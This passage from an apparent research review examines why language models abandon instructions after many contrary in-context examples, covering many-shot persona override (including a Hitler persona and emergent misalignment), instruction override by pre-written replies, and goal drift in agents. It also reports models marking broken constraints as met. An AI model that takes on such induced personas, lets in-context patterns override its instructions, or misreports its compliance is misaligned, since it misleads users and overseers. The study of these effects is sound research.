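Bigelow and colleagues interpret the push as a change in the model's starting belief and the examples as evidence. The probability of behaviour that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). The crossover point, N*, is where the log odds equal zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model already favours the persona, or is evenly balanced, before it sees any examples.

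With no push and the invented values b = −6, γ = 1.5 and 1−α = 0.5, the log odds are −6 + 1.5√N.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of override |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 99.8% |

The crossover point is (6/1.5)², or 16 examples. The first example adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.19, but the probability still rises fastest around the middle of the table. A push of +3 would lower the crossover to 4 examples, and a push of −3 would raise it to 36.

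If b were −12 instead of −6, the crossover would come at 64 examples, so doubling the initial resistance quadruples the number of examples needed. Safety training that only lowered b by some finite amount would delay the crossover but not prevent it if the context window were long enough. Anil and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which assumes that models perform Bayesian inference over their context.

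### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with about eight billion weights, and repeated them on two others of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered yes or no when asked whether they would say a given statement. The tests covered five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so repeating one word could not produce the effect.

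They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 strengths of push. For each combination, they averaged the results of 100 randomly drawn prompts, which gave 725 averages for each model and persona. They then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to these averages. In each fit, they left out a few neighbouring push strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest.

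For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for the held-out data correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for crossover points was 0.97, compared with 0.91 and 0.97 for the other two small models. The formula also fitted a model with 70 billion weights, with an overall correlation of 0.98, although that model took on the personas after only a few examples. On a task where the examples swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", the correlation was 0.96, but the model needed many more examples.

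Four fitted numbers account for a lot of data, but the held-out data were push strengths, and the fits always included prompts of every length. The results therefore do not show that someone could use tests with ten examples to predict what a model will do after a hundred. At high strengths, the push also made answers drift towards chance, even with many examples in the prompt. The experiments set examples against trained behaviour, so they provide little evidence about how a written instruction such as "answer in Russian" would enter the formula.

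### Narrow examples and broad personas

If examples are evidence about a persona, they should also affect behaviour that none of them demonstrates. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026). Their prompts contained harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his daily habits and musical tastes, written as questions and first-person answers. No single fact identified him, but after about ten, Llama 3.3 70B started to identify itself as Hitler. Another model scored how well Llama's answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, matched the values expected of an assistant. The average score fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions it fell less, from about 91 to 74.

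The formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted the rise of the Hitler persona well, with a crossover at about six facts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a familiar persona has an advantage over a set of separate small changes because it explains many different facts at once. Opposing evidence had the expected effect in most cases. After Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona, putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt recovered 68 percent of the lost score when the training was light, but only 14 percent when it was heavier.

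Two of Berczi and colleagues' results are harder to explain. After light training, the first four to eight ordinary answers made the Hitler persona more likely, although the content of those answers pointed the other way. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data closely enough to trigger the persona before the content took effect. The method also failed completely with three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with up to 90 facts. Perhaps these facts don't point to any persona that is common in pretraining text, but that explanation, though reasonable, came after the result. To predict such failures, researchers would need a separate way to measure how probable a persona is at the start.

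Related evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the examples change the model's weights. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training models on insecure code made them misbehave on many other subjects. This did not happen when the training data gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as teaching security. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but with a harmless purpose it no longer suggested a malicious author.

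Early attempts to produce the same effect with examples in a prompt failed, but Afonin et al. (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, later found that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misbehaviour. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a possible reason why models generalise so widely. In their fine-tuning experiments, a model could learn to misbehave on only one subject, but general misbehaviour fitted the training data better and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary pretraining text. This is consistent with the general persona having a higher starting probability, although they did not study examples in prompts.

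### Instructions as evidence

In the evidence view, an instruction is evidence of what people want, just as the examples are. It may be very strong evidence, but enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with examples, using a biased coin. Some prompts gave the percentage of heads, and others listed a series of flips.

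Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, largely regardless of the stated percentage. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially when told that the coin always or never landed heads. A list of just three flips noticeably improved the predictions, and longer lists improved them further, but even with 100 flips the predictions did not fully match the coin's bias. These results are only indirect evidence about instructions, because a sentence about a coin is a description, not a command. They do suggest that models can more easily use a pattern than a statement of the same fact.

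*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* describes a closer test, in which a single sentence changed the effect of an instruction. Roksana Goworek and Haim Dubossarsky told the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then gave it one more sentence and an incomplete sentence to finish. They used 30 words, making 870 ordered pairs.

One illustration uses the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse". On their own, instructions of this kind raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 percent in sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word in its new sense, made little difference, but adding "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" more probable than "letter" again. Without an instruction, these added sentences had almost no effect.

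A simpler explanation is priming, in which a word becomes more likely simply because it appeared recently. Priming would account for both of these results, since the model favoured whichever word was in the extra sentence. It fits less well with another condition, in which the instruction was to read "mouse" as "letter" and the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model less likely to write "mouse" where it would normally write "letter". Goworek and Dubossarsky say their results cannot separate a change in interpretation from priming and other effects of context, and they tested only one model. But the experiment does suggest that the number of examples alone is a poor measure of evidence, because one sentence can have a large effect or none depending on the instruction before it.

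### Averages and discounts

Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes averages over many prompts, and they report that it fits these averages better than the raw data. A smooth average can hide very different behaviour. If the probability of override is 50 percent after 16 examples, the model might have an even chance of override in every conversation, or it might be firmly committed to the persona in half of them and firmly against it in the rest. De Jong's proposal about the residual switch cost raised the same problem, since a mixture of prepared and unprepared trials can look like partial preparation on average. Bigelow and colleagues compare their result to findings that groups of people can make optimal judgements even when the individuals do not. That is a fair defence of the formula as a description, but the average is not enough to tell whether a particular conversation is about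 to go wrong.

Another difficulty is that the formula discounts later examples, so each adds less to the log odds than the one before. Under Bayes' rule, independent and equally informative examples would all add the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from observed learning curves. Arora and colleagues have tried to derive a scaling law from Bayesian inference itself.

Gupta and colleagues found a different kind of discount, which applies to older evidence. They gave models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75 percent of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25 percent of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, did not match the models' predictions. The match was much better, and in some cases nearly perfect, when they multiplied the weight of all earlier evidence by a number slightly below one at each new flip. If that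 number were 0.9, a flip from ten steps earlier would count about a third as much as the latest.

A defender of the Bayesian view could reply to both findings that plain Bayesian updating treats the examples as independent and the task as fixed, and that neither assumption is reasonable for real text. Fifty replies from one conversation are weaker evidence than fifty replies from separate conversations, because whatever caused the first probably caused the rest. Topics and speakers also change, so recent text is often a better guide to what comes next. A Bayesian model that accounted for this would discount examples too.

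This reply defends the view but makes it harder to test, because if researchers can choose the discount after seeing the data, the theory can fit almost any smooth curve. But the two discounts lead to different predictions about order. Only the number of examples matters in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, whereas Gupta and colleagues' formula implies that twenty French replies followed by twenty Russian ones should have a different effect from the same replies in reverse order.

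### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a test that did not depend on any particular starting belief. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It can predict the next flip immediately, or it can first make up 25 more, add them to the prompt and then predict. The made-up flips contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same either way. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the observations doesn't matter.

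Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 25 made-up flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 flips, the models fell outside that range more often. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short written records of symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

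The failure matters for agents and long conversations, in which a model keeps reading its own output. If the model lacks the martingale property, its own replies can push it steadily in one direction although it has learned nothing new. A model with the property could still drift within a single conversation. For example, a chance reply in French could lead a perfectly Bayesian chatbot to give more French replies. The property only requires such shifts to balance out across many conversations.

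Some of the failures over long runs could come from small errors adding up. Falck and colleagues point out that even if a model is unlikely to go wrong at any one step, a long run will probably contain a mistake. At 1 percent per step, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63 percent. They tried to allow for this by using fairly short runs and removing outliers, and still found clear departures.

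Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, because rearranging the same examples can change a model's prediction even when their order carries no information. But they argue that it is more useful to ask how much worse the model's predictions are than a Bayesian learner's. They measured the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip.

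After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction. These figures include a small adjustment that protects against extreme probabilities. On a harder task, predicting the next digit in pairs of numbers with a linear relationship, the 7-billion-weight model lost 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. Chlon and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each outcome as often as it has appeared. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian learner's, especially with few examples. With many examples, the rule and the Bayesian learner make nearly the same predictions, so the comparison is less informative for long prompts.

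A model can have a low average loss and still show the failures that Falck and colleagues found, because an error too small to matter in one prediction can grow when the model takes its own output as input. The evidence view is therefore better supported for prompts whose examples someone else wrote than for conversations that the model largely wrote itself.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion weights on evidence that arrived one turn at a time. When the evidence was a series of coin flips, the models usually adjusted their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models tended to adjust too little, while larger ones often became too confident and pushed their predictions towards 0 or 1. The small models could also give visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived in a single message.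 In another experiment, models judged who was at fault in a social conflict. They favoured the person describing the conflict more when they talked with that person than when they only read the same account.

Samanta and colleagues also separated two steps that the evidence view treats as one. They showed models 50 film ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types, then asked them to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. So a model can have good information about the hidden cause of what it has read and still fail to use it in its next answer.

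## Second view: earlier replies persist and interfere with the instruction

On the interference view, each French reply makes the museum chatbot more likely to reply in French again simply by being in the context, much as a task that someone has just finished can interfere with the next one. The evidence view attributes this effect to what the replies suggest about the chatbot's users, but on the interference view that matters much less. The replies should then keep much of their effect even when they carry no information about what people want, or when people have made clear that they want something else.

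### Repetition without a message

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, tested the effect of repetition alone. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt, the probability that LLaMA-7B would continue "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then repeated thousands of other sentences, some from Wikipedia and books and some made of random words. After ten repetitions, every model they tested gave the repeated sentence a much higher probability, even when its words were random. Repeated random words give a model no evidence of what anyone wants, except perhaps that the text repeats itself.

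The repetition does not have to be exact. Yan and colleagues kept just two tokens the same in each sentence and replaced the rest at random. The first token still came to predict the second. The second token's probability rose from about zero to 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The effect was stronger in larger models. In the museum chatbot's prompt, the label that opens each assistant turn precedes French text fifty times, so the model might link the two in the same way, even if no two replies are alike.

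### Induction heads

Researchers understand part of the mechanism. Language models process text through a series of layers, which contain components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. Some heads, called induction heads, match the current text to an earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat" more likely as the next word.

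*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred together in training. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how strongly each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one in random text. About 3 percent scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98.

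Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models over the course of training. The models' ability to use earlier text (in-context learning) improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the models' design in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational.

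Exact copying cannot explain why a model answers a new question in French. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some attention heads copy more loosely, continuing a context in a similar way to how a similar earlier one continued. They found heads that copied literal sequences and also seemed to handle more abstract patterns. Another possible explanation is function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that encode a whole task.

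*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which one winning entry was an early test of this tendency against an instruction. Models had to complete a sequence of six symbols that alternated between A and B but ended "unexpectedly", so the right answer after A, B, A, B, A was another A. People found this easy, but nearly all the larger models scored zero, while the smallest model in most series did slightly better. GPT-4 was among the few large models to get any right. The instruction was vague, and these models are now several generations old.

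### Fifty contrary replies

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many contrary replies it takes to override a clear instruction. In each conversation, a user first asked for a certain kind of answer to every question. Between 1 and 50 questions followed, each with a pre-written assistant reply that gave a different kind of answer. The model then answered one more question itself. In one version, similar to the museum case, the user asked for translations into Russian, but the pre-written replies were all in French.

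The experiment covered 13 models and 16 instructions. Camassa and Shiller added three of the instructions later and tried them on only three models. Five of the original 13 instructions called for a fixed output, such as answering "USA" to everything when the earlier replies all said "EU". The other eight called for fuller tasks, such as translating, writing code in a particular programming language or adopting a casual style. For each instruction, a model went through 35 conversations at each of 12 lengths, with the temperature set to zero.

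On average, the models followed the instruction 27 percent of the time for fixed outputs and 43 percent for fuller tasks. Half of the 12 conversation lengths had eight replies or fewer, so an average over only the longer conversations would be lower. The table also gives the first length at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed outputs: followed | Replies to reach half | Fuller tasks: followed | Replies to reach half |
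|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
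| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Llama 3.3 never followed the instruction less than half the time on fixed outputs, and it still followed it 95 percent of the time after 50 contrary replies. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this. A single contrary reply reduced GPT-5.2's rate to half or below on fixed outputs, but on fuller tasks it kept following the instruction longer than any other model. Its exact score on fixed outputs is uncertain, because Camassa and Shiller give 10 percent in their main table and 17 percent in a later one, without explaining the difference.

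Camassa and Shiller found that training made some difference when they tested OLMo at three stages. After fine-tuning on ideal replies alone, it followed 4 percent of instructions, whether they asked for a fixed output or a fuller task. Further training on people's preferences between pairs of replies raised this to 11 percent for fixed outputs and 22 percent for fuller tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. Even the better versions never followed a fixed-output instruction after 16 or more contrary replies.

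All 13 models were available by May 2026, and there appears to be no published repeat of the experiment on newer ones.

### Why varied replies help

In the fuller tasks, unlike those with fixed outputs, the model has to use the content of each question, and its replies vary from one turn to the next. Camassa and Shiller separated these two differences with two kinds of follow-up. In the first, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities" after earlier replies that all said "economics". This requires reading the question but gives one-word answers. In the second, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal after earlier replies about geography, or the other way round. These replies vary but don't depend on the question.

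| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% | 39% |
| Label the question | 20% | 17% | 93% | 43% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% | 57% |
| Fuller tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% | 55% |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output protects an instruction. Induction heads can copy an exact match from identical one-word replies, but not from varied sentences. This favours the interference view, because a geography fact contradicts an instruction to write about animals about as clearly as "EU" contradicts "USA". If the replies acted only as evidence, it is not obvious why the one-word replies should be so much harder to resist.

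The results support this view for only two of the three models. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction less often when the replies varied, so something other than copying must have affected it. The varied replies were also longer, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of variety.

### Trained values and written reasoning

Models kept following an instruction longer when it agreed with their training. They followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32 percent of the time and one to say "I hate being helpful" 18 percent. For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33 and 23 percent. A few models accounted for most of the difference. Averaged over both pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of the instructions that agreed with its training and 6 percent of those that did not, while Gemma-3 27B showed no difference. On the fuller tasks,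 the average gap was only four percentage points, and Kimi K2 followed the instructions that disagreed with its training more often, by 51 points.

This fits both views. In the evidence view, training changes the starting odds, while in the interference view, a trained habit strengthens the effect of whichever it matches, the instruction or the earlier replies.

Models did considerably better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5.2 went from 17 to 64 percent on fixed outputs and from 57 to 92 percent on fuller tasks, and Hermes-4 70B went from 2 to 68 percent and from 4 to 60 percent, respectively. Reasoning also helped in a different kind of test. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, made more errors when their earlier answers contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even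 when every earlier answer was wrong.

Camassa and Shiller reproduce some of the reasoning Hermes wrote when it still failed. In one case, after 43 French translations, Hermes reasoned that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake and answered in French, as the evidence view predicts. In another, after eight replies of "EU", it identified those replies as mistakes, concluded that it should answer "USA", and then answered "EU". If its written reasoning reflected its view of the task, Hermes had correctly inferred what the user wanted but still followed the pattern. These examples are hand-picked, and written reasoning is not always a reliable record of what produced an answer, but they suggest that the same model can fail in both ways.

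### Models' forecasts of their own behaviour

Camassa and Shiller also asked models, just before the last question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. They did this only for fixed outputs. The predictions were right 83.5 percent of the time, which is less impressive because most models nearly always followed the pattern and nearly always predicted that they would. Overall, models followed the instruction in 27 percent of these conversations but predicted that they would in only 14 percent. Llama 3.3 followed it in 93 percent but also predicted this in only 14 percent.

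Asking for a forecast also changed what some models did next. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 followed the instruction from 10 percent to 33 percent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 41 percent to 14 percent. Asking a model what it is about to do is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will still follow its instruction.

### Wrong answers and long histories

Other experiments suggest that earlier replies also persist in more ordinary conversations, where the replies are merely mistaken. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the prompt, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. In tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38 percent on spatial reasoning problems and 40 percent on coding. Smaller models generally did worse the more often the same mistake appeared. For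 multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random, so these were not just mistakes the models would have made anyway.

This also seems to happen in everyday use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to search 150 real conversations for turns where a model relied too heavily on its own earlier replies. Haiku flagged about 14 percent of turns, and the most common problem was that the earlier replies overrode what the user now wanted. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the accuracy lost in long conversations by removing the assistant's earlier replies.

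*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that as a model wrote each token of a new reply, it attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies, as it would if it were copying them line by line. The longer the history, the more attention went to those replies and the less to the system prompt, which may contribute to goal drift. Attention to earlier replies does not prove that they influence the new one, but removing old exchanges improved performance, even though it left the agent with less information about what it had already tried. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 54 on average with its full history and 69 when the researchers cut the history back to the latest exchange each time it reached twelve exchanges.

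### Changing the task in mid-conversation

In the examples so far, the earlier replies were wrong or went against the instruction. Interference should also occur when they are correct answers to a different task. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this systematically, in *LLM Task Interference*. They gave models several questions from one task with correct answers, then a question from another task, and compared each model's accuracy on that final question with its accuracy when the question was asked alone.

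The effect varied by model and task. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 8 to 23 percent in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, though for GPT-3.5 the fall was smaller than the margin of error. After six film reviews to classify as positive or negative, GPT-4 and Llama got worse at algebra, but Mistral improved by 12 percent. When the order was reversed and the last question was about a film review, most changes were small. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the size of the effect and how different the two tasks were.

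Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, extended the test to images. They also changed the comparison, testing a history from a different task against an equally long history from the same task, so that both prompts contained earlier exchanges. In all four models, switching from text to images did far more harm than the reverse. GPT-4.1-mini's scores on image tasks were 19 percent lower after one text exchange and 35 percent lower after five. Its scores on text tasks were about 1 percent higher after one image exchange and 4.5 percent higher after five.

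In the new comparison, part of the drop may come from losing the help of same-task examples rather than from interference. Those examples show a model what kind of answer will score well, such as a one-word reply or a caption in a certain style. Gupta and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem but gives less consistent results.

### One bad example among eight

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, study conflict among the examples themselves. In one task, a model must infer from examples which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. If seven examples treat it as addition and one as multiplication, a learner that allows for an occasional error should choose addition.

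The four models tested, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, were often misled by a corrupted example. Across two tasks, a single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy still fell when there were seven good examples. When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule in 81 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. The harm also depended on the corrupted example's position in the list, although that position carried no information about the rule.

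Jiao and colleagues traced this to two sets of attention heads. Heads in the early and middle layers attended too strongly to certain positions, so a bad example there had an outsized effect. Heads in the late layers then shifted from favouring the correct rule towards favouring the corrupted one. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10 percent, which is evidence that they help cause the errors. Weighing the examples equally would not produce this pattern, although the discount for older evidence seen in the coin-flip experiments might partly explain the effect of position.

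### Could persistence be sensible?

A defender of the evidence view can reply that carrying on as before is often reasonable. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the user asks for Russian, receives French up to fifty times and never complains. A human assistant who joined at that point might well conclude that French was acceptable. Expecting repetition also helps a model predict ordinary text. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again.

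Finding induction heads does not answer this objection, because a model may make a reasonable inference by copying. Olsson and colleagues named the heads after inductive reasoning for this reason. To separate the two views, an experimenter has to either keep the earlier replies the same and change what they imply about what people want, or remove the replies and keep the implication.

| Change to the museum conversation | If the replies act as evidence | If the replies interfere |
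|---|---|---|
| Users object to every French reply | French becomes less likely than with no French replies | French stays more likely than with no French replies |
| A note reports that users accepted fifty French replies, which the prompt leaves out | French stays likely | Most of the effect disappears |

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, ran an experiment much like the first of these on small agents. When an agent's tool call (a command sent to another program) fails, the software normally adds the failed call and the error message to the prompt so that the model can correct itself. Gumaan measured the probability of the same call before and after this addition, using six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights.

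In all six, the failed call became more likely. Its log probability rose by 17.4 on average, or about 1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one went from 6 percent to 54 percent. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. This splits the change into two parts:

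total change = effect of the call's presence + effect of reporting that it failed

For the largest model, the total effect was 13.9, with 11.7 from the wording of the call and 2.2 from the error message. The error message therefore made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name. Across all the tests, the wording of the call accounted for 83 percent of the effect. When the models repaired programs instead, the error message made them less likely to repeat the faulty code, but this effect was far too weak to offset the copying.

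Gumaan's results also match the second row of the table. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect, while telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not reduce it. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake. So an agent can also repeat itself without interference from its history.

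This is strong evidence for interference, but only in very small models. Within each model family, the larger model copied less, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to models many times the size. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models by showing them a wrong solution to a problem before they attempted it. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in many open-weight models, and it still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, the new attempts also resembled the wrong solution in structure. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the paper tested only on competition mathematics, lost at most about six points after one wrong solution, and nothing on some sets of problems.

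For instructions, the closest test is another part of Camassa and Shiller's experiment. They told six models at the start that the coming replies were pre-written and would stop at some point, which should remove most of the replies' value as evidence. With the "USA" instruction, Gemma-3 12B improved from 14 to 54 percent and GPT-5.2 from 73 to 90, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7 to 11, and Llama 3.3 fell from 100 to 52. The average gain of eight points was too small to distinguish from chance. The warning also reminded the models to follow the instruction, so the gains may have come from the reminder and not from discounting the replies. A better test would leave out the reminder and have the user reject each contrary reply as it appeared.

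## Third view: the instruction is remembered but does not govern action

Suppose someone interrupts the museum chatbot after fifty French replies and asks which language the developer specified. It answers "Russian", then gives the next visitor the opening hours in French. On the third view, the model retains the instruction and its original meaning, but the instruction doesn't control what the model does, as in human goal neglect.

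To show that a model remembers an instruction but doesn't act on it, a researcher needs correct recall and contrary action in the same run. If the model recalls the instruction in one conversation and breaks it in another, it may have lost track of it in the second. Asking about the instruction can also act as a reminder and change what the model does next. The cleanest method is to copy the conversation partway through, ask about the instruction in one copy and continue the task in the other.

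### Recall and action in the same conversation

Zhu and Yuan (2026) used this method on seven models in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. A user set a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked related questions that did not mention it. After 3 to 12 turns, they checked whether the next reply answered the question and followed the rule. Of 875 replies, 79 failed this check. They then asked for the rule in a separate copy of each of those 79 conversations, and the model stated it correctly in 70.

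Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 43 of the 70 failures with correct recall. The other models show a similar pattern in fewer cases, recalling the rule correctly in 27 of 32 failures. Some of these failures may not be neglect, because a reply that followed the rule but answered the question badly also counted as a failure. The figures for different kinds of rule are also unreliable. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4 percent overall but no higher than 96 percent on any kind of rule.

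In a longer test, the other six models still recalled numerical rules perfectly after 50 turns, but only 79 percent of their replies followed them. All five failures involved counting something within the reply. A model can miscount even when the rule is guiding its reply, so these failures look more like poor counting than a lack of control.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found much higher rates of failure when the user repeatedly asked for revisions. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget. The user then asked them to make the proposal more novel, strengthen its design or add a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. Every complete answer to the last of these requests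 passed the accuracy test, but many final proposals departed from at least one constraint.

The share depends on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it ranged from 8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42 to 99 percent. In most of the departures that Opus found, the proposal stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. Human raters, who checked a smaller sample, found an outright violation in 8 percent of proposals written in a single reply and 37 percent of those written under pressure.

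Another possible explanation is that the models did try to apply the constraints but misjudged the result. Kruthof asked the models to list the constraints with each final proposal. In 229 cases, the list included a constraint that the proposal departed from. The model marked that constraint as met in 223 of these cases and never marked one as broken.

The user's requests also compete with the brief. On the evidence view, a user who keeps asking for additions may seem to care less about the budget, although the system prompt told the models to stay faithful to the brief. Kruthof replies that all the models received the same requests and responded very differently. That rules out a uniform tendency to obey the latest message, but some models could still give it more weight than others do.

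Making the models restate the brief twice during the task lowered the failure rate from 55 to 36 percent for Qwen3-235B but left Llama's almost unchanged, at 92 percent. If the models had only forgotten the constraints, restating the brief should have helped both.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a longer task to measure goal drift. An agent manages a hedge fund's portfolio, using simulated tools to buy and sell stocks each quarter. Its system prompt sets one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks that grow fastest have high emissions, so the agent cannot pursue profit and low emissions at once.

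In some runs, emails and news articles pressed the agent towards the other goal without instructing it to change. In others, the system prompt instructed the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters.

Arike and colleagues calculated two scores, each relative to a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

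drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test

drift through inaction = share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks in the test − the same share in the baseline

If an agent puts 80 percent of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline but 60 percent in the test, its drift through action is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero.

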